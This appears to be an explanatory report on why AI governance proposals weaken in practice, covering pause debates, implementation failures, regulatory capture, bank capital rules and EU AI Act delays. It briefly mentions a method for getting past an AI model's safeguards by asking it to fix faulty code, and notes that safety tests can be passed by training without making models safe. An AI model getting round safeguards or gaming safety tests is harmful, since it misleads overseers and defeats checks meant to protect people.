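# Why AI governance proposals struggle in practice: institutions, coordination and uncooperative actors

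## What does the objection claim, and who makes it?

AI governance means deciding and enforcing how people may develop and use artificial intelligence. Its tools include laws, treaties, technical standards and AI companies' own policies, and proposals range from safety tests before release to a worldwide halt in training more capable systems. Almost all of these proposals face the same objection, which makes two claims. The first is that rules have to pass through governments and companies that are slow, short of staff and expertise, divided and open to lobbying, so the rules that reach developers differ from what the drafters intended. The second is that if some developers make sacrifices for safety and others refuse, the careful ones fall behind and the least cautious end up with the most powerful systems.

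A dispute in June 2026 illustrates the claim about institutions. The White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, the method amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code, and it exposed only weaknesses that two other models found easily. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz calls that impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code can also find the weaknesses in it. His account is hostile, but if he is right, the government had the legal power it needed and too little technical understanding to use it well.

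OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, illustrates the claim about refusers. In 2025 it revised its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which safeguards it requires for which dangerous capabilities. The revision says OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that companies are under pressure to add such clauses because every week they hold back, rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. The clause lets the least careful serious competitor lower OpenAI's standard, even though OpenAI might have preferred a higher one.

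### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises, the objection runs like this:

1. A rule changes what developers do only through institutions. Somebody has to interpret it, hire inspectors, read the reports and punish breaches.
2. Existing institutions fall short of that. They lack staff, expertise, legal powers or political backing, or the industry they oversee has bent them to its own advantage (regulatory capture).
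3. Some companies or countries will not adopt the rule, or will adopt it and cheat.
4. Compliance costs speed, since tests, safeguards and pauses all take time and money.
5. In AI, speed brings influence, so lost speed moves influence to those who did not comply.
6. Therefore the rule either achieves less than its drafters promised or leaves the world less safe than before.

The last line combines two conclusions that need separate support. The weaker conclusion, that rules achieve less than promised, needs only premises 1 and 2. The stronger one, that rules make matters worse, usually rests on premises 3 to 5.

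Either claim can be true without the other. A law that made developers file a safety report with an office that had nobody to read it would achieve almost nothing, but the report would take only a few days to write and no developer would fall behind because of it. In another country, an excellent regulator might order a one-year halt in training. Every company under its authority would stop as ordered, and rivals abroad would use the year to overtake them.

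The two claims are partly in tension. A rule that nobody enforces slows nobody down and cannot give rivals the lead, so the strong version requires the rule to restrain at least some developers. Both claims can hold when enforcement is uneven. If conscientious or highly visible developers obey while the rest ignore the rule at little risk, weak institutions do cause it to backfire.

### Who makes the rules, and what they need

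States make AI rules by passing laws and controlling exports. International bodies broker treaties and standards. Companies write their own policies and lobby over the rules others make. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, also lists chip suppliers, standard-setting organisations, universities and civil society as having some leverage. Most of the argument, though, concerns a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

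State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It depends on staff, money, expertise, legal powers and political backing, and a shortage of one can waste the others. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in the summer of 2026, originally gave enforcement to a single Under Secretary of Commerce and permanently barred the states from acting in that official's place. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that if the official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could enforce it.

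In a collective action problem, all would gain from joint restraint, but each has reason not to restrain itself alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as the two-player form of this problem, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, yet any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers described their position in the same way in a July 2026 open letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately limiting the speed of development, which they call pacing. The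 signatories are well placed to know how strong the pressure is, but this is also a convenient belief for a company's staff. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) quotes a former Microsoft executive's reply: "It is their company. They could just stop."

Competition law is one reason the companies don't simply reach an agreement among themselves. Nicholas Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of US antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing, even where both would clearly help. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The objection is that the world has little capability restraint, and that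 acting as though it had more can do damage.

### Belrose: the pause that governments would really enact

The fullest statements of the objection concern the most drastic proposal, a pause in frontier development. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a written debate on such a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) described an ideal pause as one that would bind every country able to build powerful AI and end gradually. She expected a realistic pause to cover the United States and some of its allies, leave out hardware research, and end abruptly.

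Belrose expected a pause to do harm in three ways. First, it would slow alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That research advances by testing ideas on real models, and a pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading system that year. Second, chips would keep improving during the pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this added power (a "hardware overhang") at once, and capabilities would jump too quickly for anyone to find and correct faults. Third, work would move underground or abroad, to laboratories renting hardware in countries outside the pause, and the researchers who moved would be those who cared least about safety.

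These dangers reinforce one another. As countries outside the pause catch up, political pressure to lift it grows, and a hurried end makes the overhang dangerous.

Parts of this case are weaker now. A pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with far stronger models to study than GPT-4. Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since written that AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer of 2026 because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) quotes him at length. If sudden jumps could happen even without a pause, avoiding them is a weaker reason to oppose one. Her argument about work moving abroad depends on neither point.

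In a later note, Belrose called her opposition "disjunctive", meaning that an advocate of a pause has to answer two separate objections. She doubts that anyone could establish a global pause that worked, and she thinks a working one would do more harm than good because the machinery to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

### Barnett: the pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett (2023) addressed the second of these alternatives in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He was unsure about the merits of a brief pause and set it aside. He worried about legal restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation, and he put the chance of this at 10% to 50%. He cited precedents on both sides. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended quickly, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests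 turned into a treaty. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a programme to close every nuclear plant in the country.

Barnett thought AI would be especially prone to the German outcome because he saw no way to prove a system safe. If lifting the pause requires such proof, the requirement won't be met. And the longer the pause lasts, the bigger the jump officials would fear when it ends, which gives each new set of officials a stronger reason to wait.

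Yet Barnett also argued that a long pause would be very hard to maintain. Governments share an interest in taxing capital but still cannot get rid of tax havens, because each haven profits from staying out. A country that developed AI alone would profit far more. The cost of training would also fall. Barnett estimated that training a human-level system would eventually take about 10^24 operations, or roughly a million dollars' worth of computing at 2023 prices. Even if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, ordinary progress in chips might cancel the increase in only a decade. Better algorithms, which come from small experiments and published ideas, would weaken the ban further, and stopping them would mean policing what people now regard as free speech. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. The entrepreneur Max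 Hodak raised a similar objection at a panel in November 2026, after the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a pause on frontier training. Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

Barnett establishes what a very long pause would require, but it does not follow that anyone would accept it. Governments that refuse can let the pause lapse, which would produce the leaky, short-lived pause that Belrose describes. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the fear of a permanent pause. She thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little, and that a society which stopped would be unlikely to forget about something so valuable. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026),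 by a writer who signs as wolajacy, argues that a pause could become permanent even without policing, because progress now depends on self-reinforcing investment. A pause would break that momentum, on this account, and markets would be slow to fund a second attempt.

### Hanson: rules that must keep growing

In *AI pause regs look risky*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, give or take a factor of three. On that trend, an answer that costs $1,000 today will cost $1 in three years. A regulator who wants to control all AI above some fixed level of power must therefore watch more companies and countries every year, and later more kinds of chip, without any obvious limit. He adds that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that agencies tend to widen their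 scope even when nothing around them changes. Regulating only the most powerful systems of the day helps less than it seems to, because if the rule holds those systems back, more developers will reach the same level and need regulating too.

Hanson's figure measures the price of getting an answer from a model, not the cost of building the model. Regulators could apply a rule to developers without tracking every customer, and the figure doesn't show how quickly the number of potential developers is growing.

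He also cites the general record of regulation. He writes that it has worked best on concrete harms in stable industries, whereas the fears about AI are vague and the industry is changing. In an earlier post, *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), he wrote that committees with the power to delay a change until it looks good have typically just blocked it, and that a committee able to enforce a global pause would need "scary huge" powers. He prefers legal liability, under which those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. He grants that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable remedies, but he doesn't think AI is that bad a problem, because he regards AI systems as humanity's descendants and sees little reason to expect them to kill their ancestors. A reader who accepts everything he says about regulators but thinks the danger is much greater could still support regulating AI.

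### Bostrom: fourteen ways to do it badly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) spends most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an idealised case in which somebody can simply choose when to launch AI far beyond human ability. He asks which date would be best for people now alive. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without this AI and 1,400 with it. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means a risk below about 97%. This calculation excludes future generations.

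He then drops the idealisation. In practice, nobody controls the date, and attempts to change it have side effects, of which he lists fourteen. Some are institutional failures. For example, regulation turns into box-ticking that crowds out real work on risk, or a national security exemption pushes development into the military. Others benefit uncooperative actors, as when work shifts to less scrupulous developers, or parties to a treaty cheat in secret and accuse each other of cheating. A few can occur without a pause. If calls for one go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning lose credibility for the next time. A campaign for a pause may also alert governments to the strategic value of AI and intensify the race.

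Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these items, and he mentions effects in the other direction, such as more money for safety work. The list is best read as a set of tests for a particular proposal, and he applies it to three designs. In the first, a developer that is ahead could spend its lead on extra precautions. This requires no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but at present any lead is a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but risks bureaucracy and militarisation. An international prohibition may become permanent or oppressive if it is tightly enforced, while loose enforcement lets development continue only in covert programmes and the least cooperative states.

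He advises moving quickly towards the capability while still being ready for a short delay just before full deployment, when researchers have the actual system to examine. He can also imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### The same premises, opposite policies

Doubts about governments lead some people to want fewer rules. The economist John Cochrane would rely on competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions instead of regulation written in advance. Barnett favours compulsory liability insurance and licences to deploy powerful systems. On international rules, the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had the bomb when governments ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired it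 since.

Distrust of regulators can also be a reason to support a pause. In a forum discussion of Cochrane's views, *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, one participant agreed that governments would regulate AI badly and for that reason favoured an international pause, which requires less technical competence. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reported a similar reply from the 2023 debate, that regulation fails in a predictable direction because it usually does succeed in preventing things. Hanson sees the same tendency but considers it the danger.

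Others accept the premises about competition and conclude that careful developers must stay ahead. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September 2026 that "You can't do safety from second place", a line Liron Shapira (2026) discussed with a guest in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. Alexander, who supports a global pause, has argued against urging single companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the global pause will probably not happen, and the world will then need safety-minded companies that are still at the frontier. Mowshowitz disagrees, and so does Geoffrey Irving (2026) in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Irving answers that a company can stop on its own, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows.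 This limits how far the company can fall behind, which makes premise 5 much weaker.

The remaining conclusion is that one enforced rule should bind everybody. Anthropic called for global coordination in June 2026, and the following week OpenAI proposed an international organisation whose powers could include slowing frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a treaty that bans it outright. Amodei's version has three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, then permission for leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on pace, then negotiation with authoritarian governments. The Irish Times supports a slowdown but says such plans will feed suspicion that the companies want a cartel with captured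 regulators. A common rule would remove the reward for staying out, but only if some body could hold every major government to it. Hanson notes that today's global regulators can mostly just scold and nudge.

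## Why do rules weaken between enactment and effect?

The claim about institutions is far older than AI. Political scientists study it as implementation, which covers everything that must happen between adopting a rule and changing what the people it governs do. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) defines this phase as starting only after a legislature has passed a law and committed money to it. In the field's best-known case, the US Congress had done both and the law faced little opposition, but almost nothing happened for years.

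### The hangar at Oakland

In 1965 Congress authorised public works in places with high unemployment and created the Economic Development Administration (EDA) to run the programme. In the spring of 1966 the EDA promised Oakland, California, about $23 million and 3,000 jobs. A large share of the money was for an aircraft hangar, described as a "$10.6 million superhangar" in the caption of an April 1966 drawing now at the Oakland Museum of California. The Port of Oakland would build the hangar and lease it to an airline, World Airways, which in return would hire long-term unemployed people, most of them from racial minorities.

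*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) traced what happened next. World Airways refused any clause that would let the EDA take money back if the airline hired too few people, and agreed only to put a hiring plan in the contract. In 1968 the port asked for nearly $5 million more, and the EDA took until early 1969 to say no. Few of the unemployed knew how to maintain jets, so the jobs depended on a training programme, which needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a California state department. After almost two years of negotiation, one of the federal departments vetoed the programme. The port did not award the contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971. By then the project had produced perhaps 100 jobs, and few of those had gone to the people Congress meant to help.

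The causes were ordinary. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that the money was available and local leaders seemed to be in favour, but people had to keep agreements they had already made, and many organisations had to give their approval. Pressman and Wildavsky called this the complexity of joint action. O'Toole also warns that they had a gripping story first and fitted a theory to it afterwards, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this one case.

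Whether the Oakland programme failed is itself disputed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland by the end of 1972. When the New York Times favourably reviewed the book, the city's mayor wrote to protest that a marine terminal and an industrial park had created over 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. Miernyk thought it hard to judge who was right, because the employment figures covered five counties and could not isolate Oakland.

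The hangar was also built, in 1972 according to the National Academies' *Strategies for Reuse of Underutilized or Vacant Airport Facilities* (2011). World Airways used it until 1986, and United Airlines then leased it for $3.4 million a year until 2003. According to Oakland San Francisco Bay Airport's *OAK Backgrounder* (2026), it had room for four Boeing 747s, and World planned to service the aircraft of 14 airlines there. So the programme delivered the building, which was the easy part to check, several years late, but the training never happened and the hiring promise was reduced to a written plan.

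### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 agreements that the project needed. Suppose each has the same chance of going through, independent of the others, and a single refusal ends the project. If that chance is 80%, which may sound high, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.8^70, or about one in six million. For even odds of getting all 70, each agreement would need about a 99% chance.

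The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the assumptions were too gloomy, because people whose request fails usually ask again. If a step has a 0.8 chance of success on each attempt and its backers can make three attempts, it fails only when all three fail, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Each step then has a 0.992 chance of success, and the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.992^70, or about 57%.

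| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 70 steps, one attempt each | All 70 steps, up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 in 6 million | 57% |
| 0.90 | 1 in 1,600 | 93% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 49% | over 99.9% |

A project's backers can also bundle several approvals into one. If each step has a 95% chance of success, ten packages all succeed about 60% of the time, compared with 3% for 70 separate steps. Backers can also secure early approvals that make later ones nearly automatic, or cut the policy down until fewer people need to agree, though this is one way rules weaken.

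Three attempts help as much as Bowen calculates only if a refusal was partly bad luck. A department that vetoes a training plan because it dislikes the plan will probably veto it again. Links between steps can also raise or lower the odds, since one minister can carry many approvals or block them all. Ernest Alexander reviewed the whole argument in *Improbable Implementation* (1989) and found that nobody had any empirical basis for the probabilities, and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. One in six million is therefore not a sound estimate of the odds that a law will work.

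Retrying also takes time. If each attempt takes a month and the steps run one after another, 70 steps take almost six years even if every attempt succeeds. At *p* = 0.8, each step needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total is a little over seven years. Unlike a hangar that opens late, a rule about a particular generation of AI models may no longer be useful if it takes effect late, so for AI the more worrying part of Bowen's reply is that many failures become delays.

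Oakland also differs from an AI law because the EDA wanted something to happen, and every missing signature stopped it. A law that forbids something can work with far fewer signatures, because a company that fears the penalty can obey on the first day. It can also work in part: if a regulator enforces three duties out of five, those three still have an effect. However, the EDA had money to offer World Airways, while a regulator mostly asks companies for things they would prefer not to do. We can't tell how these differences balance out by counting steps, because that depends on what goes wrong at each step. Several of the usual problems are worse for AI than for airports.

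### The regulator knows less than the company

A regulator knows only what a developer reports about a model, while the developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and which results it left out. Regulators in other fields manage this gap by prescribing the evidence. For example, a drug company must run specified kinds of trials, and officials can assess the results without the expertise to develop the drug themselves. This depends on agreement about what makes a good trial.

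There is much less agreement of that kind about AI. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. The EU and the US both wanted developers to notify the government about very large models, but no method existed for checking whether somebody was training one. All three governments wanted developers to assess the risks of their systems, but many risks had no test, and researchers doubted that some of the existing tests measured the right thing. American and Chinese documents called for the protection of personal data, but nobody could reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting some of a language model's training data. Some of these tools have improved since, but where they haven't, regulators have to rely on what companies tell them.

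*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether it has received any. A company might comply fully with the law by explaining how its system reaches decisions, yet give outsiders no means to check the explanation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) adds that trade secrets are a legal obstacle to outside inspection, and that courts have little practice with the probabilistic evidence that a case about an AI model would involve.

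Closing the gap between enactment and effect takes skilled staff. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agency needs to use AI responsibly itself: staff who can test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it. An agency that oversees other people's systems needs much the same skills, along with lawyers, auditors and specialists in the fields where the systems operate. It also needs funding that continues after the strategy is launched. Frontier developers want to hire many of the same people and can pay far more. An agency that can't hire them will tend to check what its existing staff can, which is usually whether a document exists and arrived on time.

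Governments can reduce both shortages by spending money on them, and Reuel and colleagues ask them to pay for research on the missing tools and for more technical experts inside government. Their evidence supports the objection better as a description of 2024 than as evidence of a permanent limit.

### The technology moves

The speed of change would be a problem even for a well-staffed regulator. Prabhakar and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of getting answers of a given quality from an AI system fell more than 280-fold over the two years to late 2024. If a government had begun drafting a rule at the start of that period based on which companies could afford a given capability, the market would have changed by the time the rule was finished.

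Rules that contain a number go out of date fastest. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Lawyers like such thresholds because a company can work out in advance whether it is covered. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so the threshold no longer reflects how dangerous a model is. Barnett estimates that training a human-level system might eventually take about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold.

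The standard remedy is to write the goal into the law and leave the details to officials, who can revise them more quickly. The AI Act does this with its threshold, which the European Commission may amend. For other duties, the Act relies on technical standards that experts write separately. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU has already postponed several duties for high-risk systems. Delegating the details makes a rule easier to update, but it adds steps after enactment that people can delay or lobby over.

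### Officials decide what the rule means

Officials have to apply a rule to individual cases, however the legislature words it. Political scientists use the term street-level bureaucracy, which they first applied to police officers and social workers, whose many small decisions add up to the policy people experience. The equivalent for AI would be the examiner who decides whether a safety report is good enough, or how long a company may take to fix a fault. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, much depended on what officials would accept as a repair.

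Offices within one agency can also apply the same policy differently. Miernyk describes how the EDA sent a task force of young staff members to hurry the Oakland project along, but staff in Washington apparently didn't share their urgency. He found no evidence that the task force sped anything up.

Discretion can weaken a rule, but it can also keep an old rule useful by letting officials accept a better test than the one in the rulebook. Without it, an examiner has to pass any company that completes the form. However, using discretion well requires the expertise that agencies find hardest to hire, and discretion gives lobbyists a reason to target officials.

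### Industry shapes the rules

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries often want regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Such a rule is worth a great deal to each company and costs each customer only a little, so the companies organise to get it without organised opposition from customers. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

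AI rules can favour large companies, most obviously through the cost of compliance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* notes that certification and repeated audits have high fixed costs. A $10 million bill that a frontier developer could easily absorb could put a small company out of business. Reuel and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could favour large, established firms. Developers can also shape the rules in their favour without any bad intentions. If only they understand the systems, officials will ask them how to write the tests, and the tests will suit their existing practice.

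Stigler's theory has exceptions. In 1978 Congress abolished most of the airline rules he had described, against the wishes of most of the big airlines, so an industry does not always keep what it has captured. The theory also predicts a regulator that is effective at keeping competitors out, which doesn't support the objection. A licence that only four companies could obtain would be bad for customers and for research outside those companies, but regulators would also have fewer developers to watch. Capture defeats a safety rule when companies use their influence to soften their own duties, and evidence that they like entry barriers doesn't establish that they have done so.

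### Bank capital: compliance without control

A company can also obey a rule completely and still defeat its purpose. Bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis is the clearest example, partly because bank regulators had long experience, strong legal powers and regular access to the banks' books, all of which AI regulators lack.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from rich countries, agreed on minimum capital for international banks. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. The committee set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its supposed risk. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital for each $100 it lent. A home mortgage had a weight of 50%, so the bank needed $4.

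Banks responded to the weights. From 2002, US regulators gave a weight of 20% to mortgage-backed securities with the highest credit ratings. A bank that sold $100 of mortgages and bought $100 of top-rated securities made from similar mortgages therefore needed $1.60 of capital instead of $4, although it was still exposed to the housing market. The issuers of these securities paid the agencies that rated them. Banks also set up separate companies, called conduits, to hold assets, and promised to lend to them if other lenders withdrew. Under the 1988 rules, these promises required no capital if they lasted less than a year, so banks commonly wrote them for 364 days and renewed them. In August 2007 the other lenders withdrew, and the banks had to take back the risk.

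The British mortgage lender Northern Rock met its capital requirement throughout its 2007 crisis. In June that year its regulator approved it to use its own risk models under revised Basel rules, which lowered the capital it needed. In July it announced a higher dividend. In September it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support, and depositors queued in the street to withdraw their money. Northern Rock had funded its mortgages largely by borrowing on financial markets, which stopped lending, a danger the capital ratio did not measure.

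Supervisors wanted safe banks but could not observe safety directly, so they used a number instead. Banks then had a reason to improve the number as cheaply as possible. This required neither bribery nor an absent regulator. The capital rules may still have done some good, since banks with no minimum at all might have held even less. After the crisis, regulators added a cruder limit that ignores risk weights, plus requirements for cash and stable funding, which shows that a regulator can repair a bad measure after seeing it fail.

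AI rules rely on similar proxies. A threshold for training compute gives developers a reason to increase capability in other ways, for instance by letting a model do more computing each time it answers. A required safety test gives them a reason to train models until they pass it, which does not necessarily make them safe. Bank supervisors had decades of data on which loans go bad, while AI regulators have no comparable record. The banking rules were also repaired after the disaster, which would be too late for AI if the first disaster were irreversible.

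### What four common tools require

These problems affect some kinds of rules more than others. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could carry out four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. One of its criticisms is that computer scientists suggest technical solutions that may be illegal, while lawyers suggest rules that may be technically impossible.

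The four tools ask different things of the institution behind them:

| Tool | What the developer must do | What the government needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or file information about a model | A standard format, staff who can understand the reports, some way to check them | Reports pile up unread, or nobody can tell if they are true |
| Registration | Tell the government that a model or training run exists | A clear definition of what counts, and a way to find those who stay silent | Developers keep just outside the definition |
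| Auditing | Let outsiders examine the model | Agreed tests, rights of access, auditors who don't depend on the company for work | The company chooses a lenient auditor or a narrow test |
| Licensing | Wait for permission to train or release | An agency with criteria, tests and enough staff to decide in time | Long delays, careless approvals, or conditions only big companies can meet |

Disclosure costs the least to start, and if the reports are public, journalists, researchers and rival companies may notice a false statement that an agency would miss. Registration requires even less of a developer, though it does little on its own. It gives the government a list of companies to regulate, but the companies it most wants to find are the most likely to be missing.

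Auditing moves the technical work out of government, which helps if the government can't hire people to do it. Someone must still decide what counts as a proper audit and who may carry one out. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have an incentive to be lenient, as did the agencies that rated mortgage securities. Definitions cause trouble here too, because under New York City's hiring law employers largely judge for themselves whether their software needs an audit.

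Licensing is the most demanding of the four tools. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says that a licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release, all of which would take months if not years to establish. At worst, according to the brief, licensing could make the public less safe by burdening smaller organisations that do useful safety research, and it could concentrate the market in a few rich companies. Many of these worries also apply to the other three tools. A licensing agency also needs legal authority, which the current US administration has deliberately not provided. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary sharing of frontier models with federal evaluators and states that it must not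 be read as authorising mandatory licences.

Guha and colleagues think a government can still reduce the mismatch if it considers what is feasible while it designs a rule. When the agency is weak, it matters especially what happens if the agency does nothing. If it never reads the disclosures it receives, or never orders an audit, the developer carries on as before, whereas under a licence the developer has to wait. Each approval the agency fails to give then holds back a model, so the arithmetic of the 70 agreements favours restraint. A legislature can set a deadline for decisions and choose what happens when it passes. If the agency is understaffed, automatic approval will let dangerous models through, while automatic refusal will hold up safe ones as well.

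## Has the European Union been able to enforce its AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act is the largest test so far of whether governments can carry out a broad law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages over the following three years. It covers any company, including American and Chinese ones, that sells AI in the 27 member states.

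As of December 2026, the results are mixed. The rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, policing or medical devices, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027. The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on time, and officials are now using their powers over the companies that build them.

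### Who has to do what

The high-risk rules follow the pattern of European product safety law. The Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, then write technical standards for how companies can meet them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most members of the responsible committee come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the resources or don't know that they can. If the process fails, the Commission can write binding specifications itself.

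Companies mostly check their own compliance. Nobody has to approve a high-risk system before it goes on sale, and outside assessment is compulsory only in limited cases. The company decides whether its system counts as high-risk, which duties follow, and whether it has met them. Even classifying a system can be hard. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, but the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

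Each member state appoints authorities to supervise the AI systems on its market. These authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, order a company to withdraw a system, and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since an amendment in July 2026, it also supervises systems whose developer built the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

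| Task | Who does it | Progress in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write technical standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC | Expected in the last quarter of the year |
| Explain which systems are high-risk | The Commission | Draft guidelines only |
| Supervise most high-risk systems | National authorities | States still settling their structure and staffing |
| Supervise general-purpose models | The AI Office | Powers in use since August |

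### How the high-risk rules slipped

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. If they arrive at the end of 2026, they will have taken about three and a half years and missed the original start date of the rules they are meant to explain. They may also give companies less guidance than they hope for. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no minimum score a system must reach to be sold.

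Member states were late as well. The Act gave them until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and about a year later they were still deciding how to organise and staff them. In a draft law of September 2025, Germany proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body. All these authorities need technical specialists, so they compete with each other and with the AI Office for the same few people.

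A company that sold hiring software was preparing for an August 2026 deadline with no standard to follow and, in some countries, no confirmed authority to consult. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, as part of a package of amendments it presented as simplification.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had to agree before 2 August 2026 or the original duties would take effect. They disagreed about the dates and about how to treat products with their own safety laws, such as toys, cars and medical devices. Industry groups argued that these products should be exempt from the AI Act. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, warned that under such an exemption a chatbot in a doll could tell a child to do something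 harmful, and nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers added rules on AI to the toy law.

The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the deadline it replaced. By then, careful companies had spent most of a year preparing for duties that might not arrive, while companies that had gambled on a delay had avoided the cost of preparing.

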